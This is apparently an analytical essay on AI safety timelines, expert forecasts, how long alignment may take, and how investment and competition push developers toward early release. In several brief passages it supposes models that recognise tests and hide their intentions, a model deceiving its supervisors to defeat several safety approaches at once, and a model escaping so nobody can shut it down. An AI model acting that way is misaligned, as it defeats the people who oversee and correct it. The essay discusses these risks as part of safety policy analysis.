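| Crashes on city streets | Yes | Mostly, from sensor recordings | Mostly |
| False answers | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Altered pictures | Yes | Yes | No, attackers adapt |
| Prompt injection | Mostly | Mostly | No, attackers adapt |
| Gaming of goals | Partly | Often | No, stronger models find new loopholes |
| Understanding models | No | Partly | No, models keep changing |

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that good tests make safety problems tractable by turning a vague aim into a concrete one. Progress on false answers fits this argument, as the lowest rates fell sharply within a year of a test that penalised guessing. But researchers have had a clear measure and perfectly repeatable failures for altered pictures for over a decade, and the best defence still fails on a quarter of them. Altered pictures are harder to solve because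 attackers study each new defence to find a way through it, whereas nobody redesigns a construction zone to confuse a Waymo car.

Alignment could resemble either case. If models misbehave because they were trained poorly, developers can find the failures and reduce them, much as Waymo reduced crashes. If a model learns to recognise tests and hide its intentions, developers face an opponent, as they do with pictures altered to fool image classifiers, and the history of that problem is the more relevant guide.

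How long a problem takes to fix depends as much on the required level of safety as on the kind of problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines": 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. Opus 5 has about 2.7 nines against a single prompt injection, which may be enough for an assistant that sorts email. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that where one failure could be permanent, no level of reliability is good enough to stop improving.

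On this record, a delay of a few months can be long enough to reduce the failure rate for a fault that researchers know how to measure. The rate of successful prompt injections fell from 5.5% to 2.0% with one new version of a model. None of the general problems described here was close to fully solved after six months, or even after four years.

Similar work may take less time from now on, because people did nearly all of the earlier research themselves. AI should help most where a computer can score the result, as with prompt injection or false answers. It should help less with understanding how models work, because researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as success.

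Gathering evidence from real use is also hard to speed up with better research tools. Waymo needed 14 years to reach its first million driverless miles. Quartz (2026) put its total at over 220 million by March 2026, which means the fleet had added about 50 million in three months. Waymo reached that pace only by putting many more cars on the road, once it had evidence from a smaller number that they were safe.

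## How much time forecasts leave, and how much researchers say is needed

Waymo could spend 14 years on its first million driverless miles because it had no deadline. Alignment researchers may have one, since they need to finish before AI can do catastrophic harm. Whether they finish in time depends on how long AI will take to reach a dangerous level of capability and how long researchers would need to make AI of that level safe. People often confuse these two quantities.

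Whether developers have to delay depends on how long the safety work takes as well as how far away superintelligence is. They would have to delay for 10 years if superintelligence is 20 years away and the work takes 30, but not at all if superintelligence is three years away and the work takes two.

The phrase "optimistic timeline" can mean opposite things. A patient hoping for a cure may use it to mean that advanced AI will arrive soon, while a safety researcher may use it to mean that advanced AI is a long way off, because that leaves more time to fix its faults.

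### From decades to years

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers and theorists when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About 170 people answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and thought superintelligence would probably follow within 30 years.

In a later series of surveys, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. In 2016, their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which included 2,778 researchers and took place after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

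These answers depend heavily on wording. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, but the answers are 69 years apart.

Forecasts from 2026 run from months to decades, partly because people are forecasting different things. Digg and The Free Press Journal reported the views of Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published its latest forecasts in November in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Two researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, debate each other in Patel's *AI researchers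 debate what we should do next* (2026). The most distant dates come from a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can | 65% chance before 2028 |
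| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team | Probably in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | 1 in 3 chance within a year, without a slowdown |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | AI able to take over the world and double the speed of science | Median of 2038 |
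| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Panel of superforecasters | AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2047 |
| Panel of experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

The panel's dates are so late partly because its definition is strict. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date is when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median dates are conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. With that 80% factored in, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance of such a system by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

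However, a model can be dangerous without outperforming lawyers and accountants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fell far short of the panel's definition. Safety research has to be done before what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before AI masters every job, if a model escapes and nobody can shut it down, or years afterwards, if developers keep control.

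A median also doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. Ord's median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a century away. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two debaters, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agree that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a plan.

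### How far to trust the forecasts

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

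AI improved at mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most forecasters expected less, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early.

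This is a good reason to suspect the panel's medians are too late, especially since the panel answered in April and May, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer. But most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or GDP by now. The panel's milestone covers every office job, so the record on mathematics may be a poor guide to it.

Forecasts of early arrival have problems too. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In November the group again moved its forecasts for automated AI research earlier, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. The group estimated that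 AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The group based its new forecasts on several trends, extended in straight lines or steady curves, and most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But much of the change in the forecasts still depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain enough that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz thinks the group is right to expect faster progress, but he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

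### How long alignment might take

Estimates of how much time alignment needs are even rougher. One of the shortest comes from Amodei, who expects that an extra year or two of work on current models, beyond whatever time remains anyway, would greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay he went further, writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

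Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. The United States might be able to slow down by a year or so and stay ahead of China, but its lead is far too short for a slowdown of many years, so Lifland concludes that the longer delay probably requires an international agreement. He reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough, though Amodei never says so outright and includes coordination with China in his plan.

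Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want the longest delay, a worldwide halt that lasts until there are good grounds for confidence that superintelligence would be safe. Researchers at the institute think this could take decades. Both men helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out their reasons:

- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
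- A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals of its own.
- Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, because developers cannot yet control what a model ends up wanting.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

If the last claim is true, developers can't use trial and error, the usual way engineers make a technology safe, because nobody would survive the first serious error. They would need to understand the system well enough beforehand, and MIRI's researchers think the field is far from that. The researchers would also rather prepare for a halt that proves too long than one that proves too short, since governments can end a halt early if the problem turns out to be easy.

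Part of this disagreement is about how safe is safe enough. Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research lowers the risk by the same proportion each year:

| Fall in risk each year | Risk after 2 years | Risk after 10 years | Time to reach a 1% risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 0.04% | about 5 years |
| 20% | 26% | 4% | about 17 years |
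| 5% | 36% | 24% | about 72 years |

In the first row, two years of work removes three-quarters of the risk, leaving a 10% chance of catastrophe. That fits Amodei's claim of a great reduction, but it is more than Lifland means by "very small". Amodei and Lifland could agree about the speed of research and still want delays of different lengths.

They also disagree about how hard the problem is. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of possible difficulties that includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP. Engineers improved steam engines by tinkering, long before anyone had a good theory of heat. Apollo took eight years, a lot of money and hundreds of thousands of people. P versus NP, a basic question about which problems computers can solve quickly, has been open since 1971.

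An Anthropic researcher uses this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. On this view, the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence that alignment is easy, because the hardest parts, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, have barely begun to matter.

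Adding researchers may not help if the work has to happen in sequence. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that cannot be done in parallel. Ten two-year steps that each depend on the result of the one before would take 20 years, even with a hundred times as many researchers. Nobody has shown that alignment works like this, and AI might shorten each step. But anyone who expects a large budget to solve the problem in two years is assuming that the research can be done in parallel.

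Christiano thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Using several approaches together might improve the odds. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But their failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a model that could deceive its supervisors might defeat all three at once. As Patel describes it, the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while they rapidly improve.

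None of these estimates is based on measurement, and each fits its author's existing position. Amodei runs a company that could probably survive a delay of a year or two but not a halt of several decades. Yudkowsky was already arguing that alignment is extremely hard long before current models existed. If the aim is a very low risk, the case for many years seems stronger than the case for one or two, because two years leaves little time to try again if a research programme fails. The case for decades depends more on whether MIRI is right that developers cannot learn from their mistakes.

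### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project turned its estimate into a detailed proposal, *AI 2040*. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under the agreement, several companies in several countries would build stronger models slowly and openly, while each government checked that the other was complying. Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the files needed to run a model. Outside researchers could then check the companies' work. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

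Plan A would still transform society quickly. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The extra decade is used to align AI, prevent any one company or country from gaining too much power, and keep the changes reversible.

The plan depends on an agreement with China. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, calls a joint system of regulation its "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander and his co-authors don't expect the agreement to last forever, so they want alignment research to get far ahead while it holds. Another weakness is that a small laboratory might find a way to build superintelligence without huge amounts of compute, which governments would struggle to detect even with an agreement.

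Delaying superintelligence until 2040 has also become harder. The plan would take a ten-year delay if superintelligence were otherwise due in 2030, but in November the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If superintelligence would otherwise follow in 2028, the plan would require a 12-year delay, and governments would have much less time to negotiate it.

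Lifland now recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. He would accept either Plan A or a stricter halt like the one MIRI proposes. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, and try to slow China down.

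### Whether decades would be enough

If the later forecasts are right, researchers might have 20 years or more even if no one deliberately delayed deployment. Universities could train several generations of safety researchers in that time, whereas in two years they could barely train any. A developer that released a new model every six months would have about 40 chances to find a fault in one model and correct it in the next, compared with four in two years. Researchers could also build better tools. For example, after a decade of work they found ways to separate a network's activity into features.

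Delay would also give governments time to work out how to verify an AI agreement. Ord points out that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to prove they were giving up nuclear bombers. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people who dismiss an AI agreement as impossible to verify have often spent less than a day thinking about it.

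But a long timeline helps only if people use the time to prepare. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey expected human-level AI in about 27 years, and half of that time has passed. Since then OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the field, has disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence, ten months after announcing it. Believing that the danger is decades away makes such decisions more likely, because it gives companies and governments a reason to spend their money on something else first.

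In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered this kind of complacency by arguing that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody could predict how long it would take to stop it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared fear of dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

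Russell also doubted that anyone could be sure of having decades. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

Astronomers can study his asteroid from the start, but some of AI's worst faults may appear only in models that don't exist yet and may not exist until near the end of the period. Kokotajlo's April forecast assumes that AI will automate software engineering once it can complete, with an 80% success rate, tasks that take a person a year. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate.

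Suppose the length of these tasks then doubled only once a year, a dramatic slowdown from the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo estimated in April. AI would reach year-long tasks in a little over nine years. It could manage tasks of about a week after four years, but would not reach three-month tasks until two years before it reached year-long ones. Half of the total increase would come in the final year. Researchers who needed to study how a model behaves over several months would therefore have only about two of the nine years to do it. They would have even less time if AI also sped up its own development, as METR's estimate suggests it has begun to.

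Decades would therefore probably be enough for faults that researchers can already observe and measure. But for faults that appear only in very capable models, the pace of progress at the end matters more than the total number of years. Ten years with slow progress at the end, as in Plan A, could leave more useful time than 30 years with very fast progress at the end.

But delaying only after building a very powerful model is risky. Christiano warns that developers' security is too weak to protect such a model or the methods behind it, so there is a good chance that either would leak or be stolen while a developer waited. He wants developers to pause improvements to their methods now, until they can keep such secrets.

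Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes later.

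## How investment and revenue press for early release

Even if researchers have decades, developers face much nearer deadlines. They order data centres and chips years ahead and must pay for them whether or not the next model is ready. They count on revenue from new models to cover those payments and persuade investors to fund the next round.

### From a data centre to a release date

Data centres take years to build, so a developer has to order compute long before it knows how many customers it will have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic would lose customers if it ordered too little compute and might not earn enough to pay for it if it ordered too much. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

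Even with that caution, Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to its filing of 10 November 2026. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That pace would bring in about $67 billion a year, so its revenue has to grow just to cover the payments due in those 12 months.

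Anthropic's customers have promised far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic is trying to move more of them to fixed multi-year contracts, and it told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

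Money turns into a release date roughly like this:

1. A developer signs contracts for compute that will become available in a year or more.
2. The developer sells shares, or its cloud supplier borrows, to pay for it.
3. Payments begin, often whether or not the developer uses the compute.
4. By then the developer needs enough revenue to cover the payments, and a stronger model is one of the surest ways to get it.
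5. Higher revenue supports a higher valuation, which helps the developer raise money for a larger order.

Financial pressure can hasten a release even when no executive demands it, because a manager deciding whether to spend another month on a fault already knows roughly when the company needs the income.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending also goes to models that customers cannot use yet. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A finished model earns nothing towards its development cost until it is released.

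### How much money is involved

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). The comparison is rough, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and many others will also earn money from the investment, but it shows how much growth investors are counting on.

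Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic at $965 billion when it raised $65 billion in May. Mills writes that both companies need to keep offering better models to justify their valuations.

Borrowing makes the deadlines for earning revenue firmer, because a company can postpone rewarding its shareholders but has to pay interest on time. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread. It also said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

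Anthropic's business is an example of a "circular" arrangement. It has agreed to buy compute from Microsoft and from SpaceX's AI division. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Microsoft and SpaceX are also among the customers that Anthropic relies on for much of its revenue. If one of these companies ran into trouble, the others could lose a supplier and a customer at once.

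### What a three-month delay costs

Anthropic's figures make it possible to estimate what a developer loses when it releases a model three months late. The example uses its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and the $70.7 billion it owes over the following year. The rest is assumption:

- The company has to pay the whole $70.7 billion whatever happens. For simplicity, all of it counts as a compute bill.
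- If the new model comes out on time, revenue grows at a steady rate every quarter.
- If the model is three months late, revenue stays flat for those three months and then grows at the same rate.

| Growth per quarter | Year's revenue if on time | Year's revenue if late | Left after compute if on time | Left after compute if late |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $85.8bn | $78.0bn | $15.1bn | $7.3bn |
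| 20% | $108.2bn | $90.2bn | $37.5bn | $19.5bn |
| 45% | $185.2bn | $127.7bn | $114.5bn | $57.0bn |

At 20% growth, the delay costs $18 billion, or about $200 million a day. The company loses 17% of its revenue, but because its compute bill stays the same, it loses 48% of what is left after paying that bill. It still has to cover staff and all other expenses from the remainder. The 45% row matches Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, though few companies could keep that up for a year.

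These loss estimates are probably too high, because a company can keep gaining customers with its existing models while the new one is delayed. If growth in the 20% case only halved during the delay, the loss would be about $9 billion.

A developer also loses less revenue by waiting when compute is short. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that when a data centre opens late, Anthropic has to limit usage, turn away new customers for a while or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. A company in that position could not have sold much more of a new model. Delay loses the most revenue when a large new data centre has just opened and is partly empty.

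Anthropic could survive the $18 billion loss in the 20% case. It had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's account, and raised another $81.3 billion in November, so the loss would use up less than a tenth of the total. For the richest developers, a three-month delay means lower profits and disappointed investors, not bankruptcy, though a start-up with the same kind of contracts and little cash might not survive. A delay of several years would be harder for Anthropic to survive, since it expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030.

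### What Anthropic's own results suggest

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45%, which implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Its revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Customers were buying older models, which were evidently good enough for a lot of work.

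Growth then slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Sales may also be weaker in summer. On 12 June the US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. They were still unavailable when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the company's plans to sell shares, appeared later that month. Because the slowdown had several possible causes, it can't show what a voluntary delay would have cost.

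The two quarters suggest that waiting costs a company fairly little while its existing products are still among the best available, but much more once customers can switch to better ones.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News calls a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

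A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and investors can react to a postponed model within minutes. If they want a return of 10% a year and a delay makes all of Anthropic's future profits arrive three months late, the company would be worth about 2.4% less. That is a loss of about $41 billion at the closing price on its first day of trading, which valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares lost 13% between the opening and the close that day, so a fall of 2.4% would hardly stand out. But a larger fall is likely if investors take the delay as a sign that the company can't build a competitive model.

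Staff also have a financial interest in the share price. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), so a delay that lowers the price costs many of them money. They won't necessarily all oppose one, though. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI developers asked for help with pacing, even though many of them presumably stood to gain from rising valuations.

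#### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic devoted 93 of its IPO filing's 335 pages to risks. Companies commonly list many risks before selling shares, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the length alone is weak evidence of caution. More unusually, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

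The company also warned investors of the opposite danger, that it may be "unable to train models that remain competitive" if it can't get enough compute or use it well. Such warnings give it some legal protection whichever problem occurs, but they don't commit it to waiting.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also thinks the filing understates how much the company would give up for safety. Anthropic plans to have AI help build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. Yet within weeks it had postponed pretraining its next model by about six weeks. So it will make some sacrifice alone, though the delay is short compared with the years that some researchers want.

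#### Who could decide to wait

Anthropic's outside shareholders have almost no power to force a release. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) explains the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held through the seven founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal motive to hurry.

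Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares as a result.

This structure lets the founders choose caution but doesn't require it. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* raises the further problem that outsiders might not notice if the company used its authority to slow a model down. Investors would see the lost revenue long before they saw any benefit.

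The founders' votes also don't provide the money Anthropic needs for compute. Its commitments run until 2045, and it may need to sell more shares or borrow before then. Investors who dislike its decisions can refuse to put in more money, even though they don't have the votes to overturn those decisions.

#### OpenAI's decision to stay private

Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would not list its shares that year while it continued its safety efforts. Altman wrote that safety measures such as monitoring have "significant costs" but that pacing would be worth it.

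OpenAI may have had reasons besides safety for delaying its stock market listing. In July, two months before the industry's leaders called for a slowdown, Brookhart and colleagues mentioned reports that the company was putting off the listing until 2027. The delay spares OpenAI from publishing quarterly results and watching a daily share price, but the investors who put in $122 billion in March still expect a return. The company has also continued to release models while private, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

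### When profit favours caution

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in February 2026 that commercial pressure was leading companies to release AI products before anyone fully understood their abilities and flaws. He told The Guardian that the result could be AI's version of the Hindenburg disaster. The airship burst into flames in 1937, killing 36 people, and the public lost faith in airships. Wooldridge imagined a deadly software update for self-driving cars or an AI-powered attack grounding the world's airlines.

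His warning is an expert's judgement, not a measurement of how often companies release too early. It also gives companies a commercial reason to wait, because a disaster on that scale would ruin those that had hurried. Anthropic told investors in its filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage Anthropic's own business.

Smaller failures cost money too, as General Motors found with Cruise. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were punishing carelessness, but many also feared that Google had fallen behind Microsoft, so executives may have learned from the episode both to be more careful and to move faster.

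Companies also face lawsuits over harm to users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Mills reports that supporters of fast development, including President Trump, say liability gives companies a reason to make their products safe. But a company earns revenue from an early release immediately, years before a court decides a case.

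Reliability can also win customers. Businesses that let an AI agent handle their code or accounts can lose money when it makes a mistake, and those that pay by use can move their work to another model. Anthropic emphasises safety to attract these businesses, according to Ortutay. Demand for reliability probably helps explain why some developers have made quick progress against prompt injection, which directly threatens paying customers.

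Some companies have given up income for the sake of caution, or say they have. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned by releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

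Restrictions on use provide a clearer example of lost income. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic expects the dispute may lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. So the company will sometimes accept a commercial loss on principle. But refusing a particular use is easier than holding back a whole model, because the company can keep selling to everyone else.

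Developers have the strongest commercial incentive to be cautious when a fault shows up quickly, harms paying customers and is easy to trace to the developer. This incentive protects outsiders much less. Hugging Face was not paying OpenAI to run the hacking tests that led to the July attack, and it could not have avoided the harm by choosing a different supplier. The incentive is also weak for rare faults, since most companies that release early will suffer no consequences.

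The profit motive is least reliable as a safeguard against catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, including the complete loss of a company worth $1.75 trillion, and a three-month delay costs $41 billion, as in the earlier example. The delay pays for shareholders only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 2.4 percentage points. If the company had to count all of the damage, a reduction of about 0.4 points would be enough. A delay that lowered the chance by one point would therefore prevent $100 billion of expected damage, more than twice its cost, but still leave shareholders worse off.

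## Why no developer wants to wait alone

Bengio and colleagues warn that a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. This pressure can lead companies to rush even when all of them would prefer to wait.

### Two companies with equally good models

Suppose two companies, A and B, could each release a new model today or test it for three more months.

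- The two models will earn $40 billion in profit between them. The companies split this evenly if they release at the same time. If only one releases early, it gets $30 billion and the other gets $10 billion.
- Each early release carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion. One early release therefore costs each company $5 billion on average, and two cost each company $10 billion.

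The table shows what each company can expect to earn.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A $20bn, B $20bn | A $5bn, B $25bn |
| A releases early | A $25bn, B $5bn | A $10bn, B $10bn |

Both companies would prefer that they both wait rather than both release early. But each earns $5 billion more by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early, and each earns $10 billion instead of $20 billion.

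Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess although both would do better if neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI industry.

### What would make waiting pay

A penalty of more than $5 billion for releasing early would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did.

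A large lead would also remove the incentive to release early. If A were a year ahead of B, it could wait three months, still be first, and still get its $30 billion. Releasing early would only add the $5 billion expected cost of a disaster.

Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and that if either releases early once, both do so from then on. A company that releases early gains $5 billion now but loses $10 billion in each later round. Waiting is at least as profitable if each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. But the threat of later losses won't deter a company that thinks the next model will decide the race, as a company expecting recursive self-improvement may.

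In this example, proof that B is waiting wouldn't persuade A to wait, because A would still earn more by releasing early. Proof matters more when the danger is greater. Suppose the first early release carries a 12% risk and a second adds only three percentage points. If B waits, A earns $20 billion by waiting and $18 billion by releasing early. If B releases early, A earns $5 billion by doing the same and loses $2 billion by waiting. Each company now earns more by doing whatever the other does, so reliable evidence that B is waiting would persuade A to wait.

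Which game best describes the AI race therefore depends on how dangerous people think AI is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

Some executives describe their own position as the second kind of game. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange from Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement.

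### The first model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up in order to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
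4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
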